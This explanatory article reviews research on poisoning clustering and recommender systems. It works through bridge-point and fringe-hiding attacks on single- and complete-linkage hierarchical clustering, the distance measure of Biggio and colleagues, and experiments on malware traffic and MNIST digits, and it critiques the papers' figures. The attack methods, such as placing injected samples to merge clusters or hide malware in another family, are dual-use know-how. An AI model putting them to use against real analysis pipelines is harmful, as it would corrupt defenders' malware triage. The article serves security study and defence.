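# Data poisoning of clustering and collaborative-filtering systems

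## What is data poisoning when the data have no labels?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters some of the data a machine-learning system learns from and so changes what it learns. Research on these attacks goes back to about 2006. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that most of this research deals with classifiers, especially image classifiers. Classifiers are programs that learn from examples with a known correct answer. But many systems learn from data with few or no such answers, and some of these systems take their data from sources that anyone can add to.

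An analyst at an antivirus company may have thousands of malicious programs and no list of which ones are related. She runs each program on an isolated machine that records what it does, then uses software to group the programs that behave alike, so that one signature or removal tool can serve a whole family. She gets the programs from VirusTotal, a service where anyone can submit a suspicious file and registered users can obtain the files. Malware writers can submit files too. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) starts from this possibility, which it presents as a realistic assumption without reporting a case. A malware writer cannot delete or edit anyone else's files, but can add files designed to make the software group programs incorrectly. The analyst then gets poorly separated families, which lead to weaker signatures, more false alarms and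 trouble finding the right removal tool.

Each file that the attacker adds is an injected sample. The attack fraction is the number of injected samples divided by the total number of samples, genuine and injected. For example, if the attacker adds five files to 95 genuine ones, the attack fraction is 5%.

### Learning with few answers or none

The analyst's software performs clustering, which means it groups similar samples together without anyone defining the groups beforehand. Suppose she describes each of five programs only by the number of network connections it opens, and gets 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15.

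Hierarchical clustering starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. The merges form a tree, with each merge drawn at the height of the distance at which it happened. Under single linkage, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. If the samples are 1, 2, 6, 7 and 15, then 1 joins 2 and 6 joins 7 at distance 1, the two pairs join at distance 4 (from 2 to 6), and 15 joins the rest at distance 8. Complete linkage uses the farthest members instead, so the two pairs would join at distance 6. To get one grouping from the tree, the analyst picks a cut distance and ignores every merge above it. With single linkage, a cut distance of 3 gives three clusters, {1, 2}, {6, 7} and {15}, and a cut distance of 5 gives two, {1, 2, 6, 7} and {15}.

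Recommenders work on another kind of unlabelled data. Collaborative filtering predicts a user's ratings from the ratings of other users. If two people gave the same scores to nine films, and one of them gave a tenth film five stars, the system will predict that the other would like it too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, treat collaborative filtering as filling in a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and mostly empty cells. An attacker who opens an account and enters ratings adds a row to this table. Such an account, with its ratings, is called a fake profile.

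Some learners use labels but have few of them. In active learning, the learner chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) explains that the simplest and most common rule for choosing is uncertainty sampling. A spam filter using this rule picks the message closest to its current boundary between spam and legitimate mail, a person labels that message, and the filter retrains. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Given forty labelled photographs of birds and fifty thousand unlabelled ones, for example, the algorithm extends the name "heron" to the unlabelled pictures that resemble the labelled herons. In both settings, an outsider with no access to the labels may still be able to supply unlabelled examples.

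### Poisoning and evasion

Data poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, which doesn't affect how the model learns. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, as when a spammer misspells the words that a filter looks for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes the two by when they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment.

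The distinction between poisoning and evasion is a little less clear for clustering. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, argue that clustering has no test phase in which a finished model is applied to new data, so an attacker can act only through the data to be grouped. This is true when the data are grouped once, but less so when a tool keeps its clusters and adds new data to them. Malheur, the open-source malware-clustering tool that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2014, can assign a new program to an existing cluster if the program lies within a certain distance of the cluster's members. Disguising a program so that this step puts it in the wrong cluster would be evasion, whereas planting files before the clusters form is poisoning.

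### The attacker: goal, knowledge and capability

In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by their goals, their knowledge and what they can do to the data. Later work on clustering builds on this model.

An attacker may aim to harm availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack makes the output worse for everyone, so the analyst's malware families become useless as a whole. An integrity attack changes the outcome for chosen samples while the rest looks normal, as when the malware's author wants one program filed in the wrong family without the analyst noticing. A privacy attack uses the clusters to infer information about the people behind the data. Attacks also differ in whether they aim at particular samples (targeted) or any sample (indiscriminate).

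An integrity attack on a classifier usually means getting something malicious past it. Unlabelled data have no "malicious" class, so the paper redefines an integrity attack as one that moves particular samples to another group with limited change elsewhere. It uses "poisoning" only for the indiscriminate availability attack and calls the targeted integrity attack "obfuscation". Both attacks change the data from which the clusters form, and both are data poisoning in the wider sense.

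Knowledge has four parts in the model:

- the data, meaning the very samples that the analyst will cluster;
- the features, meaning the numbers that the system computes from each sample;
- the algorithm, including the rule for cutting the tree;
- the parameters with which the algorithm starts.

An attacker may have each of these in full, in part or not at all. An attacker without the data may collect a stand-in dataset, called a surrogate, from the same source and use it to prepare the attack. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in 2014) describes a parallel framework for classifiers that adds a fifth part, feedback, such as the labels a running classifier returns when the attacker sends it test inputs. The clustering version may leave feedback out because an analyst who clusters files in private returns none to the attacker.

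The attacker can add at most *m* samples and cannot change or remove the others. Each feature of an injected sample must also stay within fixed bounds, such as the smallest box that contains all the genuine data. In the example with five programs, the box runs from 1 to 15, so the attacker may inject a program with 4 connections but not one with 30. These bounds apply only to feature values. The attacker still has to build a working file that produces those values, which can be harder than choosing them.

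Li and colleagues limit the attacker of a recommender in much the same way. The attacker may add a limited number of fake profiles, each with a limited number of ratings within a fixed range. Li and colleagues count fake profiles as a share of genuine users only, so their 10% is an attack fraction of about 9.1%.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

With goal, knowledge and capability fixed, the best attack is the solution of an optimisation problem:

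maximise E_θ∼μ [ g(A′; θ) ], subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A).

Here A is the set of samples that the attacker starts with, Ω(A) is the collection of all sets that the attacker could turn A into and add, and A′ is the set the attacker chooses. The symbol θ stands for the data, features, algorithm and parameters together. Since the attacker may be unsure of these, μ is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The function g scores how well A′ serves the attacker's goal. The attacker chooses the set in Ω(A) with the highest expected score under μ.

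Perfect knowledge is the case in which the attacker knows all four parts. The distribution μ then puts its whole weight on one θ, and the average disappears. For the indiscriminate availability attack the problem becomes

maximise d( C, f_D(D ∪ A′) ), subject to A′ ∈ Ω_p,

where D is the genuine data, C is the clustering of D without any attack, and Ω_p contains every set of at most *m* points inside the box. The expression f_D(D ∪ A′) means: cluster the genuine and injected samples together, then strike the injected ones from the result. The starting set A is empty, because these injected samples have no job except to spoil the clustering.

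In the targeted version, the attacker instead chooses a desired grouping and minimises the distance between it and the grouping that results, under a limit on how far each attack sample may move from its original form. The comparison now includes the attack samples, because the attacker's aim is to control where they are placed.

Neither problem has a simple solution for hierarchical clustering. No formula predicts how adding a point will change the tree, and a single point can leave the clusters unchanged or merge two of them. Biggio and colleagues therefore used search rules that add one sample at a time. Most of these samples are bridge points, which lie between two clusters and cause the algorithm to join them.

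### Measuring harm without a right answer

Damage to a classifier is easy to define as the difference in its error rate on held-out labeled examples when it is trained with and without the injected samples. A clustering has no known answers to compare with, because the analyst is clustering the data to find out which groups exist.

So the 2013 paper measures change instead. The reference is the clustering that the same algorithm would have produced from the genuine data alone, and the harm is the distance d between that clustering and the one produced under attack. To compute it, write a clustering of n samples into k groups as a table Y with n rows and k columns, with a 1 where a sample belongs to a group and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying Y by its transpose Yᵀ gives an n × n table of pairs, in which the entry for samples i and j is 1 if the two share a cluster and 0 if they do not. With Y′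 as the table for the clustering under attack, the distance is

d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖,

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add up the squares, take the square root.

For hard clusters, where each sample belongs to exactly one group, this reduces to something simple. An entry of the difference is 0 if the pair's status stayed the same, and 1 or −1 if the pair came together or came apart. The diagonal is all zeros, since every sample shares a cluster with itself before and after. Each changed pair appears twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). If P pairs changed, the squares add up to 2P, and therefore

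d = √(2P).

In the earlier example of five programs, clustered by single-linkage with a cut distance of 3, an attacker injects a sixth program with 4 connections. It lies at distance 2 from both the program with 2 connections and the one with 6, so their clusters merge, and the genuine programs now form the groups {1, 2, 6, 7} and {15}. Four pairs that used to be apart are together (1 with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 6, 2 with 7), so d = √8, or about 2.83. If the attacker had chosen 11 connections instead, the injected program would have been at distance 4 from its nearest neighbours and formed its own cluster. The analyst would see one more group, but d would be 0 because no genuine pair would have changed. The measure leaves out injected samples because otherwise an attacker could increase d by changing only how their own files are grouped.

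Biggio and colleagues describe d as the number of changed pairs, but it is the square root of twice that number. In their 2014 study, they reported a distance of 250 on 329 malware samples and interpreted it as 250 changed pairs. If they computed this distance with their own formula, it means 250²/2 = 31,250 changed pairs out of 53,956, or about 58%, and they understated their result by a factor of 125. The maximum value of d is √(n(n − 1)), which is about 328 for 329 samples, so 250 is about three quarters of the maximum. Because the maximum depends on n, distances from datasets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

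The measure gives more weight to some kinds of damage than others. Merging a cluster of *a* members with one of *b* members changes *a* × *b* pairs. Merging two clusters of 50 changes 2,500 pairs, while merging a cluster of 99 with a single sample changes 99. An attacker who maximises *d* will therefore target large clusters where possible.

A change in the clustering is not necessarily harmful. If the original clustering was poor, a large d might mean little, or in principle even an improvement. The 2014 study allows a partial check because its malware had family labels from an antivirus scanner. These labels can be used to compute the F-measure, which is high when each cluster contains mostly one family and each family sits mostly in one cluster. Biggio and colleagues compared attacks that maximised d without using the labels against an attack that directly minimised the F-measure, and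 the two did similar damage. This result is reassuring, but it covers only single-linkage clustering on two malware datasets.

Recommenders have a similar problem, because the ratings that users would give to items they have not rated are unknown. Li and colleagues therefore use the unpoisoned system's predictions as a reference and sum the squared differences between these and the poisoned system's predictions over all the missing ratings. In active and semi-supervised learning, researchers can avoid this problem by holding out some labelled examples and measuring ordinary test error.

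### Why assume an attacker who knows everything?

In the 2013 and 2014 clustering experiments, and in Li and colleagues' attack on recommenders, the attacker has perfect knowledge. The usual justification comes from security engineering. A designer who only patches holes after attacks is always behind, so Biggio and colleagues recommend a what-if analysis before deployment that simulates attacks and makes few assumptions about what will stay secret. Li and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They add that an attacker may easily learn a recommender's algorithm and even its settings, for instance from an insider. NIST likewise says that full-knowledge attacks test a system against the worst adversary and are useful for judging defences.

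A successful attack of this kind proves that a small set of added samples can do the observed amount of damage to this algorithm on these data. It leaves open how likely anyone is to find that set, and how much damage an attacker with less information could do.

A failed attack would be only limited evidence that a clustering algorithm is safe. If the best possible attack under perfect knowledge did no harm, every weaker attacker would fail too, but the search rules for clustering do not guarantee finding that attack. Biggio and colleagues speak of an upper bound on the damage, but they measured a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might do more. Their malware experiment suggests this, because a search rule that needed less computation overtook the rule that re-ran the clustering for every candidate and kept the best. They also gave the defender unusual help. After each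 injected sample, the algorithm could choose whichever cut came closest to the clustering without attack. A real analyst could not do this because she never sees that clustering.

Miller and colleagues object to assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, except where a public-domain classifier is used for some purpose other than security or where the attacker is an insider. They also doubt that outsiders could control as much as 5% of the training data in the spam-filter attack they discuss. Cinà and colleagues keep the full-knowledge setting for worst-case analysis but grant that it does not always represent practical cases. They ask researchers to study attackers who know less and control less.

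Malware clustering fits the assumption better than most of the systems Miller and colleagues had in mind. Malheur is a security tool with public code, so anyone can learn its features and algorithm. The cut distance depends on how the analyst calibrates the tool, but as Biggio and colleagues point out, an attacker can guess low and compensate by adding more samples. The exact dataset is harder to obtain. An attacker would have to prepare the attack on a surrogate dataset and rely on transfer, meaning that the attack also succeeds against other data. The 2013 and 2014 papers both leave testing this to future work.

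## How can a few added points ruin a hierarchical clustering?

The bridge point predates the 2013 framework and comes from work on surveillance, where some of the people in a dataset want the analysis to fail. In his 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, Dutrisac divided surveillance into collecting information, analysing it and acting on the result. He argued that existing ways of resisting surveillance dealt with collection and action but neglected analysis. He then attacked three common analysis techniques, including clustering, and found that the attacks worked surprisingly well.

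Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, argue that the records of people with something to hide are unusual because the activity behind them is illicit, but only slightly unusual because these people try to appear normal. They therefore expect such records to form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, rather than lone outliers or distant groups. They report that many mainstream clustering algorithms cannot detect these fringe clusters, and that a few carefully chosen extra records subvert more sophisticated algorithms.

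Biggio and colleagues credit this early work with two techniques, the fringe cluster and the bridge. To form a fringe cluster, the attacker places records so close to the border of an existing cluster that the algorithm counts them as members. This suits an integrity attack because the rest of the grouping stays almost unchanged. For an availability attack, the attacker can use a bridge, which can disrupt thousands of records that the attacker never touched.

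In *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, Skillicorn (2009) concluded that analysis in adversarial settings has to keep adapting as both the adversaries and what is normal change. In *Recent Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, he writes that a model that simply fits the data best is unhelpful because it gives adversaries predictable ways to hide and to manipulate. Single-linkage clustering with a known cut distance is very predictable, and a small example shows how an attacker can use this.

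### One bridge, worked through

Suppose an analyst describes each of six programs by one number and gets 0, 0.9, 2, 5, 6.1 and 7. She clusters them by single linkage with a cut distance of 2.2. Neighbours within {0, 0.9, 2} and within {5, 6.1, 7} are at most 1.1 apart. The gap from 2 to 5 is 3, which exceeds the cut distance, so she gets these two sets as separate clusters.

An attacker now submits a program with the value 3.4. Single-linkage merges it with the left cluster at distance 1.4, measured from the program at 2, then merges the enlarged cluster with the right one at distance 1.6, measured to the program at 5. Both merges happen below 2.2, so all the programs end up in one cluster. Each of the three programs on the left now shares a cluster with each of the three on the right, which changes 9 pairs. The distance measure from the 2013 paper gives d = √18, or about 4.24, out of a maximum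 of √30, or about 5.48, for six samples.

The effect depends on the added program's position. At 2.5, it would have joined the left cluster without connecting it to the right one, since the distance from 2.5 to 5 is 2.5. The attacker would have hidden the program at the fringe of the left cluster without changing how the genuine programs were grouped.

### How many bridges does a gap need?

Let G be the distance between the closest members of two clusters, and let h be the cut distance, which the analyst keeps fixed. Suppose the attacker places b points at equal intervals on the straight line between those two members. They divide the gap into b + 1 steps, each of length G/(b + 1). Single-linkage joins the clusters when no step is longer than h, so the attacker needs b + 1 ≥ G/h. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

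b = ⌈G/h⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, G/h is 3/2.2, or about 1.36, which rounds up to 2 and gives one bridge. No cleverer placement would do it with fewer points. Any chain from one cluster to the other has to cover a distance of at least G in steps of at most h, unless a third cluster lies on the way and supplies some of the stepping stones.

The formula does not depend on the number of genuine samples. If the gap is 10 and the cut distance is 2.2, the attacker needs four points, which is an attack fraction of 3.8% with 100 genuine programs and 0.004% with 100,000. The damage, however, grows with the dataset. If n genuine samples form two equal clusters, joining them changes n²/4 pairs, so d = n/√2. When n is large, the maximum is close to n, so d stays at about 71% of the maximum.

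Bridge points also automatically satisfy the usual limits on an attacker. A point on the line segment between two genuine samples always lies inside the smallest box that contains the data, so a check for extreme feature values would miss it.

The formula assumes that the gap stays open and that the analyst keeps h fixed. More genuine data may put more samples near the edges of the clusters and narrow the gap, which helps the attacker. But it may also let the analyst use a smaller cut distance, and halving h roughly doubles the number of bridges needed. Most importantly, the attacker has to know where the gap is, which in practice means knowing the actual samples at least approximately.

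### Finding the right gap among many

A real dataset has several clusters and several features, and the attacker has to decide which clusters to join first. The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues adds one point at a time, using the list of gaps between clusters that the single-linkage tree already contains. They judged that trying random sets of points and keeping the most damaging one would take a very large number of clustering runs. *Sonic*, by Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, later sped up a search of this general kind by using clustering algorithms that update their result as points arrive.

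If the analyst's cut leaves k clusters, the tree has k − 1 merges above the cut, because each merge reduces the number of clusters by one. Under single-linkage, each merge links the closest pair of samples across two clusters. The attacker's candidate points are the midpoints of these k − 1 links. The attacker adds one candidate to the data, clusters everything again, reads the new gaps between clusters from the new tree, and repeats until the budget of m points runs out.

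Biggio and colleagues tried three ways of picking the midpoint.

Under the rule called Best, the attacker adds each candidate in turn, re-runs the clustering, and keeps the candidate that gives the largest d. With k clusters, this takes k − 1 runs for every injected sample.

With the Hard rule, the attacker avoids those runs by assuming that each midpoint will join its two neighbouring clusters and calculating d on that assumption. The rule therefore favours gaps between large clusters. The assumption may be wrong when the gap is too wide for one point to bridge.

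The third rule, Soft, makes the same guess but replaces all-or-nothing membership with fractions. A sample deep inside a cluster belongs to it almost entirely, while a sample near the border belongs partly to the neighbouring cluster. The paper estimates these fractions with a Gaussian kernel, a function that gives nearby samples a high weight and distant samples a low one. Its formula multiplies a term for the size of the cluster by an average over the cluster's members, and the cluster size cancels. What remains is

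membership of sample i in cluster c = Σ_{j in c} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/s) ÷ Σ_{all j} exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/s).

In words, it is the share of the sample's weighted neighbours that belong to the cluster. The bandwidth s sets how far a neighbour's influence reaches. If s is tiny, each sample's own weight dominates and the fractions return to zeros and ones, while a huge s gives every sample the same fractions. Biggio and colleagues describe these limits the other way round, which does not fit their printed formula. They set s to the average distance between pairs of samples.

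The fractions help because the true d changes in jumps. Consider two large clusters with a gap that takes three points to bridge. Under Best, the first point seems useless because it joins nothing on its own. The attacker therefore uses the point to join a smaller pair of clusters that needs only one, and may never start on the large pair. The fractional score changes gradually, so a point that makes progress towards a large merge can score higher than one that completes a small merge.

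Midpoints are quick to find, but bridging a gap with them can take somewhat more points than necessary. If the gap G is five times the cut distance h, four evenly spaced points bridge it. An attacker who repeatedly adds midpoints reduces the spacing to 2.5h after one point and 1.25h after three, so bridging the gap takes seven. In general, repeated halving takes fewer than 2G/h points.

### Why the clusters broke up instead of merging

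In the 2013 experiments, the attack mainly broke the clusters into many small ones, rather than producing the few huge clusters one would expect from the formula for the number of bridges. This happened because Biggio and colleagues helped the defender by re-cutting the tree after each injection to stay as close as possible to the original clustering.

In the six-program example, suppose the analyst may lower the cut distance from 2.2 to 1.5 after the attacker adds a program at 3.4. The added program still joins the left cluster, at distance 1.4, but the merge with the right cluster, at 1.6, is now above the cut. Both original clusters return intact, so d is 0 and the single bridge has no effect.

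Now let the attacker add two programs, at 3 and 4. The steps across the gap are all 1, which is shorter than the step of 1.1 inside each original cluster. No cut can now separate the two sides without also breaking them:

| Cut distance | Groups among the genuine programs | Changed pairs | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | six single programs | 6 | 3.46 |
| 0.95 | {0, 0.9}, {2}, {5}, {6.1, 7} | 4 | 2.83 |
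| 1.05 | {0, 0.9}, {2, 5}, {6.1, 7} | 5 | 3.16 |
| 2.2 | one cluster of six | 9 | 4.24 |

Cutting the dendrogram at 0.95 favours the defender most, and it gives four clusters instead of the original two. An analyst who kept her cut at 2.2 would get one big cluster, which is worse damage.

Against a defender who can move the cut like this, the attacker must keep each step across the gap no longer than w, the longest step inside the clusters. This takes ⌈G/w⌉ − 1 bridges, which is ⌈3/1.1⌉ − 1 = 2 in the example. The size of the dataset still does not appear in the formula, although w tends to shrink as genuine samples fill in the clusters.

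This way of choosing the cut makes the reported damage conservative in one respect, because any other permitted cut would have given a d at least as large for the same injected points. But it also means that the fragmentation in the results reflects how the experimenters cut the tree. In a system with a fixed cut distance, the same points can cause wholesale merging.

### What the attack did to points, malware and digits

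Biggio and colleagues ran the attack five times on each of three datasets, with a fresh random sample each time. For comparison, they also injected points using two methods that don't use the tree. Random places a point at a random position in the box that contains the data. Random (Best) draws k − 1 such points, tries each, and keeps the most damaging, so it tests as many candidates as the Best rule for bridges.

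The simplest dataset has 80 artificial points in two dimensions, arranged in banana shapes and cut into four clusters. The attacker added up to 20 points, an attack fraction of 20%. The algorithm could produce between 2 and 50 clusters in response. The three bridge rules did similar damage, clearly more than random points, and raised the number of clusters from 4 to between 7 and 14, depending on the rule. Random points also did noticeable harm, since in two dimensions a point placed anywhere in the box has a fair chance of landing somewhere useful to the attacker.

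The malware experiment used a simplified version of an existing system for grouping malware by its web traffic. The original system works in two stages, of which Biggio and colleagues kept the first and coarser one, and they replaced its clustering algorithm with single-linkage. They described each malware sample by six numbers:

- how many GET requests it sends, which ask a web server for data;
- how many POST requests it sends, which deliver data to a server;
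- the average length of the web addresses it contacts;
- the average number of parameters in its requests;
- the average amount of data its POST requests carry;
- the average length of the responses it gets.

They rescaled all six to lie between 0 and 1. Each run drew 475 samples from a pool of 1,000 that several sources had collected in March 2010. The experimenters chose the initial number of clusters, about nine, using the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are compact and far apart. The attacker then added up to 25 samples, or 5%.

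Here the Soft rule gradually pulled ahead of the others as the attack fraction approached 5%, because it targeted clusters that were too far apart for a single point to bridge. Adding wholly random points left d at zero. The algorithm put each one into its own cluster, so the number of clusters rose by one with each injection.

The features in this experiment make the attack fairly plausible in practice. A malware writer can make a program send more requests or longer ones, and someone who also runs the server can control the responses. Biggio and colleagues note that they could turn changes in the features directly into changes in the samples, and that richer features may make this much harder. They attacked a complete published tool, Malheur, only in their later malware study.

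The third dataset consisted of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Each image has 784 pixels, which serve as its features. The experimenters computed the average 0, the average 1 and the average 6, and kept the 700 images closest to each average. For every run they drew 330 of each digit, giving 990 images in three clean clusters. The attacker could add up to 10 images, or 1%, and the algorithm could then divide the data into up to 100 clusters.

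Just two injected images, or 0.2%, already caused significant damage. The number of clusters immediately jumped to the maximum of 100. The first images that the bridge rules produced looked like blends of a 0 and a 6, and of a 1 and a 6. Random images looked like noise, were far from all the other images, and did no damage.

The table gives two measures of how the clusters changed, averaged over five runs at the highest attack fraction for each dataset. Split is the number of final clusters that an original cluster is spread across, and Merge is the number of original clusters that have members in a final cluster. A value of 1 for both means no change.

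| Injected points | Banana, 20%: Split | Banana: Merge | Malware, 5%: Split | Malware: Merge | Digits, 1%: Split | Digits: Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 | 1.22 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 | 1.21 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 34.0 | 1.02 |

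The paper's formulas define Split and Merge as the maximum over all clusters, but the reported numbers only make sense as averages. A maximum is a whole number in each run, and five whole numbers can't average 1.02. An average over clusters is exactly 1.02 if three digits each spread over 34 clusters, which makes 102 memberships in 100 final clusters. Reading Split as an average also resolves a discrepancy in the malware experiment, where the paper gives about nine initial clusters in one place and three in another. Nine clusters that each split into 2.4 to 2.8 parts give roughly the 20 to 25 final clusters that the paper reports, while three would give seven or eight.

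Hard and Soft broke up the original clusters most, while Best merged more of them. The difference between Hard and Soft is small compared with the variation between runs. On the malware data, for instance, Soft has a Split of 2.76 with a standard deviation of 0.84, and Hard has 2.41 with 0.73, so five runs are too few to tell which of the two splits clusters more. The difference between bridges and random points is much larger, at least on the malware and the digits. Random (Best) merged some malware clusters but split none.

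The Split of 34 for the digits can overstate the damage, because the measure counts a single stray image as a cluster, just as it does a group of 200. Suppose, for illustration, that 33 images break off singly from each digit and leave a core of 297. Each digit then has 34 clusters, as in the experiment, about 31,000 pairs have changed, and d is about 249. If two of the digits had merged completely instead, 330 × 330 = 108,900 pairs would have changed, and d would be about 467. A cut that minimises d will therefore keep two digits apart even if that leaves a great many fragments. This agrees with the Merge value of 1.02, which means that at most two of the 100 final clusters contain more than one digit. An analyst might still recognise the digits, though she would have to look through 100 groups instead of three.

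### Why high-dimensional data broke so easily

Biggio and colleagues point out that the 784 dimensions protected the digits against random points but made them much more vulnerable to well-placed ones. This may be because an attacker facing a movable cut needs only ⌈G/w⌉ − 1 bridges, where G is the gap between the clusters and w is the longest step inside a cluster. One midpoint halves the gap, so it is enough whenever w is at least half of G.

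In two dimensions, 80 points can form tight clusters with wide gaps between them. But two handwritten 6s differ in many pixels, so even neighbouring 6s are some distance apart, and the gap to the nearest 0 may be less than twice that distance. If so, a single blended image can bridge the gap in steps no longer than the distances between neighbouring 6s. To remove the bridge, the analyst has to cut the dendrogram so low that many 6s are separated from their neighbours. This explanation fits the sudden jump to 100 clusters, although the experiment did not test it directly.

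A random image fails for a related reason. In a box with hundreds of dimensions, almost every point is far from all the data, so a random point is very unlikely to land in the narrow gap between two clusters. An attacker who has the data can find that gap immediately from the tree. The attacker's knowledge matters far more for the digits than for the banana points. Adding features may help careful attackers, even if it discourages careless ones.

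The clean starting clusters also limit how far the result extends. The experimenters kept only images close to the average of their digit, which gave single-linkage three groups it could find. On ordinary noisy data, single-linkage often joins clusters without any attacker because stray genuine samples form bridges between them, an effect statisticians call chaining. The experiment therefore shows how fast a good single-linkage clustering can collapse, but single-linkage might not have produced a good clustering from messier data in the first place.

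### Hiding 3s among the 6s

The 2013 paper also tested the targeted integrity attack. Biggio and colleagues kept the 990 images of 0, 1 and 6 and added 100 images of 3, again close to that digit's average. Without an attack, the 3s form a fourth cluster. The attacker controls only the 3s, about 9% of the images, and wants the algorithm to group them with the 6s.

For each 3, the attacker finds the nearest 6 and moves the image towards it in a straight line. If a is the original image and t is the nearest 6, the altered image is

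a′ = a + α(t − a), with α = min(1, d_max/‖t − a‖).

No image may move farther than d_max. If d_max is 0, the image doesn't change. If d_max is at least the distance to the nearest 6, α is 1 and the image becomes a copy of that 6. For values in between, the image becomes a blend of the original and that 6.

The experimenters again chose a cut that favours the defender, this time the one closest to the clustering with the 3s unaltered, where the 3s have their own cluster. As d_max rose, this cut first split the 3s into two or three smaller clusters, which kept some of them separate from the 6s. When d_max reached about 3 to 4, the attack succeeded almost perfectly, leaving three clusters, with the 3s and 6s together and the 0s and 1s undisturbed. Many of the altered images still looked like 3s at this point.

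When the distortion limit, d_max, rose above 4, the attack became less effective. The number of clusters went back up to four, and some of the 3s separated from the 6s again. Biggio and colleagues called this surprising. They explained that at moderate distortion, some of the altered 3s form a bridge between the two clusters, connecting the remaining 3s to the 6s. With more distortion, those images move into the cluster of 6s and leave a gap, so the algorithm can separate the remaining 3s. The attack cannot keep getting less effective, because once d_max exceeds the distance from every 3 to its nearest 6, all the 3s become copies of 6s and must join their cluster.

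The success at moderate distortion suggests that the attacker could turn a handful of images into bridges instead of altering all 100. This would help a malware writer considerably, since most of the malicious programs would need no changes. Biggio and colleagues proposed this attack but did not measure how well it works.

Fringe hiding and bridging are therefore more closely related than their separate definitions suggest. Under single-linkage, a sample can hide in a cluster it doesn't resemble, as long as a chain of close neighbours connects it to that cluster.

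### Complete-linkage: the same bridge does less

Biggio and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of single-linkage to its definition of the distance between two clusters, which is the distance between their closest members. Stanford NLP's *Single-link and complete-link clustering* describes this rule as local because it ignores the overall structure of the clusters. A bridge point works because it changes the small area where two clusters come closest. Complete-linkage uses the distance between the farthest members, which a bridge point does not reduce.

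Suppose the analyst clusters the same programs, at 0, 0.9, 2, 5, 6.1 and 7, using complete-linkage and the same cut distance of 2.2. Without an attack, 0 joins 0.9 and 6.1 joins 7, both at distance 0.9. The program at 2 then joins {0, 0.9} at distance 2, because 0 is the farthest member. The program at 5 joins {6.1, 7} at distance 2 in the same way. These two clusters would merge only at distance 7, the distance between the programs at 0 and 7, so the analyst gets the same two clusters as before.

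When the attacker adds the program at 3.4, it is 1.4 from the program at 2, so these two merge before 2 can join {0, 0.9}. The new pair cannot join {0, 0.9} below the cut, because the distance from 0 to 3.4 is 3.4. The final clusters are {0, 0.9}, {2, 3.4} and {5, 6.1, 7}. The added program has pulled 2 away from its two companions, so 2 pairs have changed and d = √4 = 2. (The illustration uses 3.4 because the exact midpoint, 3.5, would be equally close to 2 and to 5, and the result would depend on how the software breaks ties.)

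If the cut distance is fixed at h, complete-linkage never puts two samples more than h apart in the same cluster. This is because it merges two clusters at the distance between the two farthest members of the new cluster. Injected samples do not change the distances between genuine ones, so the guarantee holds for genuine samples however many are injected. In the example, every program on the left is at least 3 from every program on the right, so no attack can join any of those nine pairs while the cut stays at 2.2.

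The attacker can still break clusters up. Suppose a second program arrives at 4.7. It joins the program at 5, which is 0.3 away, and this pair cannot join {6.1, 7} because 4.7 and 7 are 2.3 apart. Both original clusters have now lost a member, 4 pairs have changed, and d is 2.83. At worst, all six programs end up alone, which changes 6 pairs and gives a d of 3.46, still less than a single bridge caused under single-linkage.

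The guarantee no longer holds if the analyst chooses the cut from the data, because injected samples may then raise the cut as well as rearrange the tree. It also doesn't cover pairs of points that are closer together than h but start out in different clusters. An attacker may be able to join such pairs.

*Poisoning Complete-Linkage Hierarchical Clustering* (Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2014) presents a separate attack on complete-linkage clustering. The abstract reports that the attack was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits, the same three kinds of data as in 2013. It does not describe how the attack selects its points or give figures for the damage. The reported result is evidence that changing the linkage rule does not make hierarchical clustering safe, but it leaves open whether an attacker has to inject more samples to do comparable harm.

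## Does the attack work on real malware data?

The 2013 malware experiment used six traffic statistics and a simplified copy of a published system. A year later, Biggio and colleagues tried the bridge attack on a complete tool, Malheur. This time they injected only samples that a malware writer could plausibly build. On an older set of malware the attack merged about 40 clusters into one, but on a newer set it stalled partway.

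### How Malheur turns a program into a point

Malware writers compress, encrypt and rewrite their files, so two copies of the same program may have little in common as files. The copies still do similar things when they run, so behavioural malware clustering groups programs by what they do. *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2009) describes the method behind Malheur. The method found 434 clusters in 33,698 programs that an antivirus vendor had gathered over seven days in August 2009. One of the largest clusters consisted entirely of a worm called Allaple. Another contained harmless self-extracting archives, which also behave alike.

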